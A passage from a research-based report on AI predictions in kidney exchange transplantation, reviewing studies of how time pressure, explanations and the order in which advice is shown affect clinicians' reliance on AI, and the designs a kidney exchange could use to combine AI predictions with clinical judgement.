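A chain can also begin with a deceased donor's kidney. The kidney goes to a patient who has a willing but incompatible living donor, and that donor then gives to another patient. Using these kidneys could start more chains than relying on altruistic donors alone. But OPTN's October 2024 policies defined a chain as starting with a living donor, so the American national programme's rules did not cover these chains.

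Only the first transplant is urgent, because the living donor can donate days or weeks later. As with a bridge donor, this delay creates a risk that the living donor will withdraw after their own patient has received a kidney.

The first patient's doctor must decide whether the patient should take the deceased donor's kidney now or wait for a living donor's kidney, which would probably last longer but may never come. A forecast of the patient's prospects in the exchange would be very useful, but if the usual American time limits applied, the doctor would have an hour or less to judge whether to believe it.

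### Why haste might change reliance

Time pressure can reduce how much clinicians gain from consulting other evidence. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions unaided, then again with a search tool for medical literature. Searching raised the share of correct answers from 36.1% to 64.7% under low time pressure, but only from 30.7% to 41.0% under high time pressure. A doctor with little time would probably also gain less from looking up the reasons behind an AI's prediction.

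People may also read the recommendation first and never form their own view. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* describes a study of judges who were supposed to review each case file and compare their own conclusion with an AI's. Under heavy time pressure, they often followed the AI without reviewing the file separately.

Others may use advice only when they are unsure, which is more likely when they have had little time to look. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 members of the public whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants answered, saw a face recognition system's answer and could then change their own. When they had guessed, they switched to the system's answer 30% of the time when it was right and 33% when it was wrong.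 When they were certain, they switched 6.7% of the time, whether the system was right or wrong. When unsure, they were more likely to switch but not noticeably better at recognising bad advice.

Relying more on advice can still be sensible, because haste also makes people's own answers worse. *The PERFORM Study* tested medical residents on obstetrics and gynaecology cases, and their accuracy fell from 73.2% without a time limit to 49.6% with one. As the previous section showed, following every recommendation improves accuracy when the software is wrong less often than the clinician. Always following software that was wrong 40% of the time would therefore have made the unhurried residents less accurate but the hurried ones more accurate, assuming its errors were spread evenly over easy and hard cases.

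### Experiments that limited time

#### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates on the screen came from a real AI, which was highly accurate on only about half the images.

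If an expert's estimate is $i$ without the AI and $f$ with it, and the AI's estimate is $a$, the researchers measured reliance as

$$R = \frac{|f-i|}{|f-a| + |f-i|}.$$

An expert who ignores the AI's estimate scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. An expert who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
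| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The rise in reliance was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but part of it may come from how the researchers measured reliance. Their formula counts any change from the first estimate as reliance, even a change away from the AI's answer, and hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next.

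The countdown did not increase the number of correct judgements that experts abandoned. A judgement was correct if it put the image on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a type of DNA test. The resulting errors were larger under the countdown, but with 19 cases in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The overall rate of 7% is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate at which experts gave in to wrong advice was higher. But nobody repeated the task without AI, so some experts might have changed their answers anyway.

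The AI reduced the average error, but of the 67 judgements that crossed the 25% line to agree with it, 38 went from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right. Accepting a kidney also involves a cut-off, since a doctor has to decide how much risk is too much. A tool could therefore improve doctors' risk estimates on average without improving their decisions.

#### Puzzles against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments with members of the public. Participants used a set of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation straight away, and others only after giving their own answer. In the timed version, a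 clock counted down from 60 seconds, but participants could carry on after it ran out.

In the second experiment, 316 people worked either with or without time pressure throughout. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half a point, and on this scoring the AI alone would have scored 70%.

| Recommendation | Followed a poor recommendation, no clock | Followed a poor recommendation, clock | Score, no clock | Score, clock |
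|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 66% | 51% |
| Shown with the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| Shown after own answer | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |

When people saw the recommendation together with the puzzle, time pressure made them significantly more likely to follow poor advice (p = 0.008). But their scores barely fell, while people without AI lost 15 points. Those who had the recommendation also answered in 41 seconds instead of 76, so the advice saved a lot of time with little loss of accuracy.

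Seeing the advice first lowered scores more for people who tended to follow the AI's poor recommendations. In a smaller group that sometimes saw the advice first and sometimes second, these people scored 55% on hard timed puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. This result is exploratory, so it needs repeating.

The first experiment, with 159 people, alternated timed and untimed blocks. Under time pressure, the rate at which participants followed poor recommendations rose only from 51% to 56%, which was not significant (p = 0.13). One likely reason is that people kept working quickly in untimed blocks that followed timed ones. Transplant clinicians, who have one hour to decide on a deceased-donor offer and two weeks to decide on a match offer, might similarly carry habits from the faster decision over to the slower one.

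#### Mixed results elsewhere

In Hua and colleagues' study, participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They changed their answer 17.7% of the time after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and participants' first answers were worse after a shorter look, so they disagreed with it more often. They could therefore have changed more answers without trusting the system more.

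Participants were not significantly more likely to accept the system's errors when they had less time to view each pair. However, the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few for a sensitive test. On the pairs it got wrong, seeing its answer reduced participants' accuracy by 44% with two seconds of viewing and 31% with ten.

Swaroop and colleagues also describe research by Cao and colleagues that limited people's time at different points in the decision. Giving people less time before their first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI. Giving them less time to reconsider after seeing its advice usually made them rely on it less, perhaps because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it.

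Time pressure can correct under-reliance. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller found in 2009 that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, people tended to follow the aid and did at least as well as it did.

In an experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, participants matched missiles to missions, a task somewhat like matching donors and patients. Time pressure made them use the automated planner more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

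These results suggest that people in a hurry often give advice somewhat more weight, but it is less certain whether they also accept more wrong advice. The experiments gave people seconds or about a minute, so they are only a rough guide to how a doctor with an hour would respond. Rosbach and colleagues add that time pressure in a real clinic usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown. A busy clinician reviewing a match offer could also feel that pressure.

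### Which decisions leave time to inspect advice

An ordinary match offer leaves the patient's team enough time to question a forecast, ask the donor's hospital about a test result that affected it, or request an extension. Acceptance criteria and pre-screening come before the match run and are even less urgent. If clinicians making these decisions cannot see the grounds for a prediction, the deadline is not the reason. Developers could disclose the method or use a simpler model, and hospitals could give staff more time to examine predictions.

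When a late test result or a withdrawal disrupts an exchange in the week before surgery, a doctor has time to check the reasons for one prediction about a replacement donor, but not to evaluate an unfamiliar model. On the day of surgery, AI may have little to add, because the decision depends on a new crossmatch or the appearance of the kidney, and a prediction made days earlier would not account for either.

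The offer of a deceased donor's kidney to start a chain is the clearest case where a prediction could matter a great deal but nobody has time to inspect it. A display that doctors can read quickly would help, such as McCulloh and colleagues' survival graph, which sped up decisions without changing them. Hospitals could also prepare by testing the model on past offers to learn where it goes wrong, and by agreeing with each patient which deceased donors' kidneys would be worth accepting instead of waiting for a living donor's. The doctor on call would then mainly have to check whether this donor met the agreed conditions.

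## Whether explanations help clinicians judge advice

A clinician with days to review a match offer has time to read an explanation of the model's prediction, but it is unclear whether reading it would improve the decision. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) describes a continuing disagreement over whether explanations in medicine must meet scientific and causal standards, or whether it is enough that a system performs well. Experiments test the narrower question of whether explanations help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

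### Logic, reasons, confidence and track record

People who call for transparency want different things. *Transparency in medical AI systems is vital, UW researchers say* (University of Washington, 2025) uses the word for various ways of clarifying how a system reaches its answers. A hospital could give a clinician at least four kinds of information about a prediction.

| Information | Invented example for a living donor's kidney |
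|---|---|
| The model's logic | A formula that adds or subtracts points for the donor's age, blood pressure and kidney function |
| Reasons for one prediction | "This donor's age lowered the estimate most" |
| A confidence level | "Eleven years, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between eight and fourteen" |
| A record of past performance | "For 300 of 400 past kidneys, the true figure fell within the predicted range" |

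A clinician can use the model's logic to recalculate the prediction and its track record to check the confidence level. This model is slightly overconfident, because its stated confidence is 80% but its predictions are correct 75% of the time.

Explanations of individual predictions are harder to check because, for an opaque model, they usually come from a separate method that estimates which inputs mattered, and that estimate can be wrong. Counterfactual answers to "why not my patient?" avoid this problem because the matching software produces them by solving the actual matching problem again.

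### The dispute over opaque models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that hospitals and courts should use models that people can follow from the start, such as point scores or short lists of rules. An explanation added to an opaque model cannot match it perfectly, she says, because a perfect match would make the opaque model unnecessary. If the explanation matches the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the clinician does not know which patients those are.

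Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. She finds that well-built simple models usually do about as well as complex ones on records of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure. Most kidney exchange data are of this kind, though scans of a donor's kidneys are not.

Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a program trained on pneumonia records that learned the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. The rule was misleading because hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The researchers noticed the mistake because they could read the rule. The committee member who questioned how the American offer tool used albumin made the same kind of check.

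The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never depended on understanding why treatments work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works. They rely on evidence that the treatment helps. London thinks developers should likewise show that a model is accurate for a particular task, and hospitals should use it only for that task. Giving up accuracy to get an explanation could harm patients. A clinician who can read a model's logic may also mistake a statistical association for a cause.

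London's argument gives no reason to choose an opaque model over an equally accurate readable one, so the two positions conflict only when the readable model is less accurate. His standard is also hard to meet for long-term predictions. Developers would have to wait eleven years to check a prediction that kidneys will last that long, and by then donors and treatments may have changed.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a doctor is justified in trusting an opaque model if the process that produces its predictions is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes tests of the software, a history of successes and failures, and the expert knowledge that went into the design. They argue that an explanation doesn't solve the problem of trust, because the doctor then needs a reason to trust the explanation. They also distinguish trusting a prediction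 from acting on it. For example, a doctor with a reliable forecast that a kidney will last eight years must still consider whether the patient should take it.

A process can be reliable on average but unreliable for a particular patient. A model trained only on adults might have an excellent record and still be useless for a child. Doctors therefore need to know which patients the record covers, even if they never see the model's logic.

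*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, focuses on explanations of individual predictions. A heatmap, for example, colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model's prediction. It doesn't show what in those parts mattered, and doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for there. Ghassemi and her colleagues think such methods are more useful to developers looking for faults across many cases, and they want thorough validation instead of explanations at the bedside.

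Written reasons can be just as unreliable. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether the medical facts that clinical AI models cited had driven their answers, and found that the models could give the right answer while citing facts that made little difference to it. Only 19.2% of the cited symptoms had driven the answer, as had 31.8% of the cited anatomical findings, the category with the highest share.

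*Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* (BMJ, 2025) points out that doctors also invent reasons after the fact, so it may be unfair to demand perfectly faithful reasons from software alone. But that does not make the software's reasons better evidence, and a colleague's hesitation can be a useful warning that fluent text does not provide.

### Transplant clinicians and a drug dose

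The most relevant experiment concerns tacrolimus, a drug that stops the immune system from attacking a transplanted kidney. Clinicians adjust the dose often because too little risks rejection and too much can damage the kidney. Clement's *Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence-Aided Immunosuppression Decisions* (2020) tested whether transplant clinicians trust AI advice on the dose more when they can see its confidence level or the reasoning behind it.

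In the experiment, 191 surgeons, nephrologists and pharmacists chose doses for several patient cases with simulated AI recommendations. On average they had worked in transplantation for nearly 11 years. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have made no dose adjustments. The advice cut the number of adjustments by about half. Some clinicians adopted it and some ignored it, but most chose a dose between the AI's and the one they would have chosen alone.

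Showing participants a confidence level, such as "95% confident", or the reasoning behind a recommendation did not affect their trust in the AI. It could still have affected their decisions, since trust only weakly predicted what dermatologists did in Küper's study.

When a clinician and an AI suggest different doses, choosing the midpoint can be sensible. If the two doses are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the midpoint has a typical error about 29% smaller than either. But a match offer must be accepted or refused, so moving halfway towards the AI's prediction changes the decision only if it takes the clinician across the threshold between the two.

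### Medical students choosing medicines

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured separately how explanations affected responses to right and wrong advice. The participants were 257 students in the fourth to sixth years of a Chinese medical degree. For each of 15 patients, they divided 100 points among five possible medicines according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, with or without a written explanation, and could move their points. The researchers paid them according to their accuracy.

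GPT-4o was correct about 73% of the time, while the students had answered 62% of similar questions correctly on their own. The table shows the average share of points the students gave to the correct medicine after the advice.

| Student's first answer | AI advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| All | Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
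| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations added 6.3 points when the AI was right and subtracted 4.9 when it was wrong. They helped students most when their initial answer was wrong, and hurt them most when their initial answer was right and the AI then gave wrong advice.

Khanna and colleagues call this a paradox, but explanations still raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall. By the break-even formula used earlier, explanations would have helped on average unless the AI was wrong more than 56% of the time. The overall gain would matter little if the AI's errors were much more dangerous than the students' own.

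The study also compared students' changes of mind with an ideal response. Suppose a student gives a medicine probability $p$ before the AI recommends it. If the AI is right with probability $\mu$, and its errors are spread evenly over the other four medicines, the probability should become

$$\frac{p\mu}{p\mu + (1-p)(1-\mu)/4}.$$

With $\mu = 0.73$, a student who starts at 30% should move to 82%. A student who moves to 93% is treating the AI as 88% accurate. Khanna and colleagues estimated the AI accuracy implied by the students' behaviour in this way. Averaged over right and wrong advice, the estimates were about 82% without explanations and 86% with them, so most of the over-reliance was present even without explanations.

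One theory is that a language model writes equally persuasive reasons whether it is right or wrong, so persuasiveness doesn't help readers tell which it is. Human explanations are different, according to research by Graeber and colleagues, because hedging and hesitation show when a speaker is unsure.

Showing students the AI's uncertainty did not stop explanations from hurting their performance when the advice was wrong. Some students saw probabilities, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. On wrong advice, explanations lowered these students' performance by 6.6 points (from 18.2% to 11.6%), compared with 3.1 points (from 10.4% to 7.3%) for the others. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make explanations more harmful, but the standard errors they report are large enough that the difference between the two drops could be chance.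 The students who saw probabilities also did better on wrong advice than the others, with or without explanations.

### Heatmaps and biased models

An explanation might be most valuable when it exposes a flaw in the model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap, which could have shown them that the model was using irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

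| Change from 73% accuracy without AI | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from biased models by about two points, which was not statistically significant. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall with heatmaps to argue that transparency can be counterproductive. This argument leaves out the larger fall without them. The heatmaps failed to protect clinicians from the bias, but the experiment does not show that they made its effects worse.

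In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the explanations failed because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model. A coloured patch on an X-ray does not show that the model is reacting to the patient's age.

Other studies of heatmaps have found equally small effects. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), adding a heatmap changed physicians' accuracy from 64% to 65% when the AI was right and from 27% to 25% when it was wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. An AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, but the further rise to 88.5% with a heatmap was not significant.

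More detail in an explanation can make clinicians less accurate. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), clinicians classified breast images about seven percentage points less accurately with two of the AI displays than with another, although AI improved their accuracy overall.

Explanations in a specialist's own terms may work better. In Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues' *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), dermatologists scored 84.0% in one part of the study with only an AI's prediction and 86.3% when they also had such an explanation. The improvement over the whole study was significant and did not depend on the dermatologists' level of experience.

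### Doctors and the public diagnosing skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation and participants with different levels of expertise. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint. All participants saw an AI's prediction and its confidence level. Some also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an older language model that can analyse images.

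In one experiment, 623 members of the public decided whether moles were cancerous. The AI was right about ten of each person's 12 images.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written by a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

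The written explanation produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. The ratio of gain to loss was nearly the same for every format, with a break-even error rate between 37% and 39%. Explanations made people follow the AI more without making them noticeably better at deciding when to follow it.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs, giving up to three diagnoses per case. Their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI and about 33% with it. The prediction alone seemed to help them most and the written explanation least, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy, whatever the explanation.

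Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article, presents this as clinicians catching the AI's errors. Some probably did, but doctors who are right only 11.5% of the time cannot become much less accurate. They also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, more than twice as often as the doctors' first suggestion, although many doctors listed its diagnosis second or third.

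A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task gives better evidence that expertise matters. The students deferred to the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. Doctors also deferred more when the AI's diagnosis came before their own, especially with a written explanation. The size of that effect is uncertain because the study had about 19 doctors for each of its eight combinations of explanation and order.

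Written explanations had one clear benefit for the doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). This held even when the AI was wrong. Doctors who know when they are likely to be mistaken can ask a colleague or order another test, though the experiment allowed neither. For members of the public, written explanations worsened the match between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

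### Why the results differ

Differences in participants' knowledge explain part of the contrast between these studies. Xu told MIT that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while other people may use the explanation to form their opinion. Khanna and colleagues' students fell between these two groups, because they often had the right answer but were not sure enough of it to reject a fluent argument for another one.

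The form of the explanation also matters. Clinicians have to work out for themselves what a heatmap means, and it seems to have little effect on them, good or bad. A written explanation connects the patient's details to a conclusion, so it can correct a clinician's mistake or cause one. Written explanations may have less effect on decisions that clinicians have made thousands of times, such as setting a tacrolimus dose.

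The studies also measured different outcomes. Clement reported trust and dose changes, and Xu and colleagues counted correct diagnoses. Khanna and colleagues measured shifts in probability, but a small shift in a student's points might not change which medicine the student chose.

None of these experiments shows that an explanation reliably helped people reject wrong advice while leaving them just as willing to accept correct advice. Chanda and colleagues' result is the most encouraging, but an improvement in overall accuracy could come from following a good AI more often.

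### What transplant professionals asked for

Subramanian, Canfield and Shank (2024), in *Designing explainable AI to improve human-AI team performance*, asked people in American transplantation what information they would want. Over nine months, 39 surgeons, other transplant staff, organ placement coordinators and kidney recipients took part in online workshops or interviews with researchers from Missouri University of Science and Technology. They discussed a mock tool that predicted whether a hospital would accept a deceased donor's kidney. The researchers showed them four versions:

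- a prediction of "accept" or "decline"
- the prediction with a confidence rating
- the same with a list of factors that raised or lowered the prediction
- the same with a measure of how sensitive the prediction was to each factor

Surgeons generally preferred a prediction with a confidence rating to a longer explanation. The longer explanations mostly repeated what surgeons already believed, so surgeons learned little from them. One would expect this agreement from a model trained on surgeons' past decisions, so it is not independent evidence that those decisions were good.

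Coordinators tended to want the most detailed version, partly to train new staff. They also have to justify departing from the usual order of offers when a kidney is hard to place, and the reasons would help. Surgeons wanted the details to be optional, for use in difficult cases where they might otherwise seek a second opinion. Targeting AI's *Nothing works without the doctor*, a separate study, reports that physicians who had tried software that predicts risks in kidney transplant care asked for better explanations and more control.

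Every group wanted to know how accurate the tool was. Participants also asked what data the developers had trained it on and where it should not be used. An accuracy figure can lead surgeons to expect far too much of a tool if the figure comes from the cases used to train it. In the researchers' own example, the model scored 0.84 on those cases but only 0.63 on cases kept aside for testing, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

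The evidence on preferences is limited because only four people from transplant hospitals attended the workshop that compared the versions. People may also ask for information that does not improve their decisions. But other research partly supports the request for accuracy figures. Subramanian and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations alone improved people's accuracy only slightly, but improved it significantly when participants also learned how accurate the model was. They also cite evidence that such information can lead even experts to trust a system too much.

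### Inspecting a prediction about a match offer

When a model predicts how long a living donor's kidney will last, the patient's team also has its own evidence about the donor. The most useful explanation would probably be a plain list of the data the model used. A nephrologist could notice that a kidney function result was out of date and ask for a new prediction with the latest one. The team could also check whether the model had used the donor's family history of kidney disease. They could then consider that history separately if it was missing, or avoid counting it twice if it was included.

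These checks concern facts that the nephrologist can look up. Judging whether the model's reasoning sounds right is much less reliable. The University of Oxford's *Transplant* project is developing a model to help decide whether a patient should accept a deceased donor's kidney or wait. The model gives reasons for each patient so that clinicians can check its reasoning against their own intuition. If both the model and the clinician undervalue kidneys from older donors, the reasons will fit the clinician's intuition even though the advice is wrong. The project also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, which could show clinicians which predictions to examine more closely.

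A forecast of what the patient would get by waiting is harder to check. Suppose the software predicts a two-year wait because the patient is blood group O, is highly sensitised and has few compatible donors in the pool. These facts may all be true, but they would equally support a forecast of six months or five years. The clinician can confirm that these factors lengthen the wait, but not by how much. A written explanation could easily make the number more convincing without giving the clinician any way to test it.

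For such forecasts, a record of past performance would be more useful than explanations. It should show how long similar patients waited after receiving similar forecasts, including patients who left without a transplant. The exchange would have to compile this record because one hospital sees too few cases. If 10% of kidneys failed early instead of the predicted 5%, the roughly 1,500 exchange transplants in the United States each year would include about 150 early failures instead of 75, an obvious difference.

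Even a national record has few unusual patients, such as the 96 in the British data at 100% sensitisation. A forecast for such a patient should come with the number of similar past cases, so that the clinician can see how little evidence supports it.

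## Ways to combine the algorithm with clinical judgement

A kidney exchange that wanted to use predictions would have to decide when clinicians see them and whose decision stands if a clinician disagrees with them. The table compares five designs. Hospitals already set criteria and pre-screen donors without AI, and some European programmes have review committees, so several of these designs would only add a prediction to an existing step.

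| Design | What the clinician sees | When | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | How each limit would affect the patient's chances | Before the match run, with no particular donor in mind | The software must obey the limits. The clinician can still refuse a donor who meets them. |
| Pre-screening of selected donors | One donor's record and a prediction | Before the match run | A "no" rules out the transplant. A clinician who said yes can still refuse the offer. |
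| Advice with the offer | The donor's record and a prediction together | After the match run | The clinician can reject the advice. A refusal stops the cycle. |
| Advice after a recorded judgement | The donor's record, then the prediction | After the match run, in two steps | As above, and the clinician can revise the first answer. |
| Committee review with an audit of refusals | The committee sees the prediction, the decision and the reason | After a refusal | The committee can ask the hospital to reconsider. A later audit can change only future practice. |

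In all five designs, clinicians keep the right to refuse a kidney for their own patient. The designs differ mainly in how many other patients a mistaken refusal affects.

### Decisions before the match run

Fixed criteria take the least time, because one decision covers every donor. They are also crude, since a maximum age of 60 excludes a very healthy donor of 61. Software could help by repeating past match runs with a limit of 65 and reporting how often the patient would have had a match. Like the counterfactual explanations described earlier, this result would come from the matching rules rather than a learned forecast.

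Leishman and colleagues thought that more deliberate use of criteria or pre-screening might have prevented some refusals over a donor's age, body mass index or antigens. They also considered surveying hospitals that reported crossmatch-related refusals.

Pre-screening takes more time but lets clinicians consider a donor as a whole. It can also reveal solutions that a fixed rule would miss. The National Kidney Registry's *Kidney Matching Tips* notes that hospitals decline many donors because of a kidney's anatomy, and that offering the donor's other kidney sometimes solves the problem. The pre-screening algorithm described earlier could limit the extra work by choosing which donors to ask about.

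### Whether advice should come first or second

Seeing a prediction along with the donor's record may influence how clinicians read the record. If they write down their own judgement first, they can compare it with the advice, but they may then be reluctant to change their judgement.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether it matters when clinicians see the AI's advice. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording their own. The second group revised only 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI.

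Whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's advice made more difference in an experiment with trainee teachers (Yan, 2026, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*). The trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom cases. The AI's recommendation was wrong in half of the cases. Trainees who saw the recommendation first copied both parts of a wrong one 47% of the time, compared with 26% for those who answered first.

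Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether judging a case before seeing AI advice protects people from being misled by it. They asked 150 members of the public to judge from witness statements whether defendants were probably guilty. In the third case, the supposed AI deliberately contradicted the evidence. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the AI's answer, 66% were correct, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the first group then saw the wrong answer and had to confirm or modify it, only 43% were correct. Few adopted the AI's answer outright, but many moved to a "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong.

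The table shows accuracy when people had both the evidence and the AI's advice. The radiologists' figures cover only the findings on which experts were expected to agree.

| Experiment | AI wrong, advice first | AI wrong, judgement first | AI right, advice first | AI right, judgement first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 62% | 66% | 96% | 94% |
| Yan | 37% | 54% | 66% | 65% |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | 34% | 43% | – | – |

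Only the difference Yan found when the advice was wrong is clearly larger than chance would explain. In a second experiment by Agudo and colleagues, with 260 people and nine cases, the difference almost disappeared. About 30% of each group answered correctly in all three cases where the advice was wrong.

Whether judging first is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong. If it raises accuracy by $a$ when the advice is wrong and lowers it by $b$ when the advice is right, it helps overall when the error rate of the advice is above

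$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

For Yan's trainees this threshold is about 6%, and for the radiologists it is 33%. The radiologists' AI was wrong on only about 6% of all findings, so the radiologists did slightly better when they saw its advice first. These thresholds are rough because the differences used to calculate them are uncertain.

Studies of doctors also have conflicting results. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians made the most accurate diagnoses when they received the AI's advice after making their own initial diagnosis, and the least accurate without AI. Those who diagnosed first were also better at telling right advice from wrong. But all of them had to think aloud, which may have made them more careful than usual.

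In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 70 American physicians who worked with a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's assessment before making their own, 82% when they saw it afterwards, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but physicians who saw the AI's assessment first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points.

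In that trial, the researchers had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced the analysis. Agreement from such a model is weak evidence that the physician is right. A kidney exchange could avoid this problem by calculating the algorithm's prediction before the clinician answers.

The effect of advice may also depend on how difficult the case is. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. AI advice given after the doctors had made their own decision helped in cases of medium difficulty but could make performance worse in difficult ones. The researchers attribute the worse performance to senior experts feeling that the AI was challenging their authority.

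Judging first takes little extra time. The radiologists spent about 190 seconds on each X-ray in either order. Everett and colleagues' physicians took an average of 57 seconds longer per case when they judged first, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions. Either delay is trivial for a match offer with a deadline of several days. Patients may also prefer this order. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, members of the public said, without being asked, that they preferred doctors to form an assessment before seeing AI support.

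### The Missouri surgeon trial

A trial at Missouri University of Science and Technology is testing when to show transplant surgeons an AI's score (Getahun, 2026, *Evaluating the Influence of AI Support on Surgeon Decision-Making in Kidney Transplant*). Each surgeon reviews 18 real donor cases, with identifying details removed, in SimUNet, an online simulator of the software American hospitals use for deceased-donor offers. Surgeons see no AI score in some cases, see it before deciding in others, and see it afterwards as a second opinion in the rest. The researchers will compare the surgeons' decisions and how long they take.

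Based on preliminary work, Getahun, Babaee and colleagues, in *The Influence of AI Support on Surgeons' Decision-Making in Kidney Transplant Cases*, expect the best decisions when surgeons see the score after making their own judgement, and the fastest when they see it first. Results from the trial itself are hard to find. It was still recruiting on 15 July 2026, according to *Participate in Study* (2026), a notice from the American Society of Transplant Surgeons. The team's earlier interviews and workshops, summarised in Missouri S&T's *WTC 2025* (2025), suggest that transplant centres favour using the score as a second opinion.

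The trial should show whether the order matters when transplant surgeons decide whether to accept a kidney. But the AI's score is the predicted probability that a hospital will accept the kidney for a particular patient, so surgeons who follow it may repeat hospitals' past mistakes.

The researchers plan to compare the surgeons' decisions with real decisions and outcomes. Outcomes are better evidence, but they exist only for transplanted kidneys. Like other experiments on deceased-donor offers, the trial leaves out how a refusal affects other pairs.

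### Other safeguards

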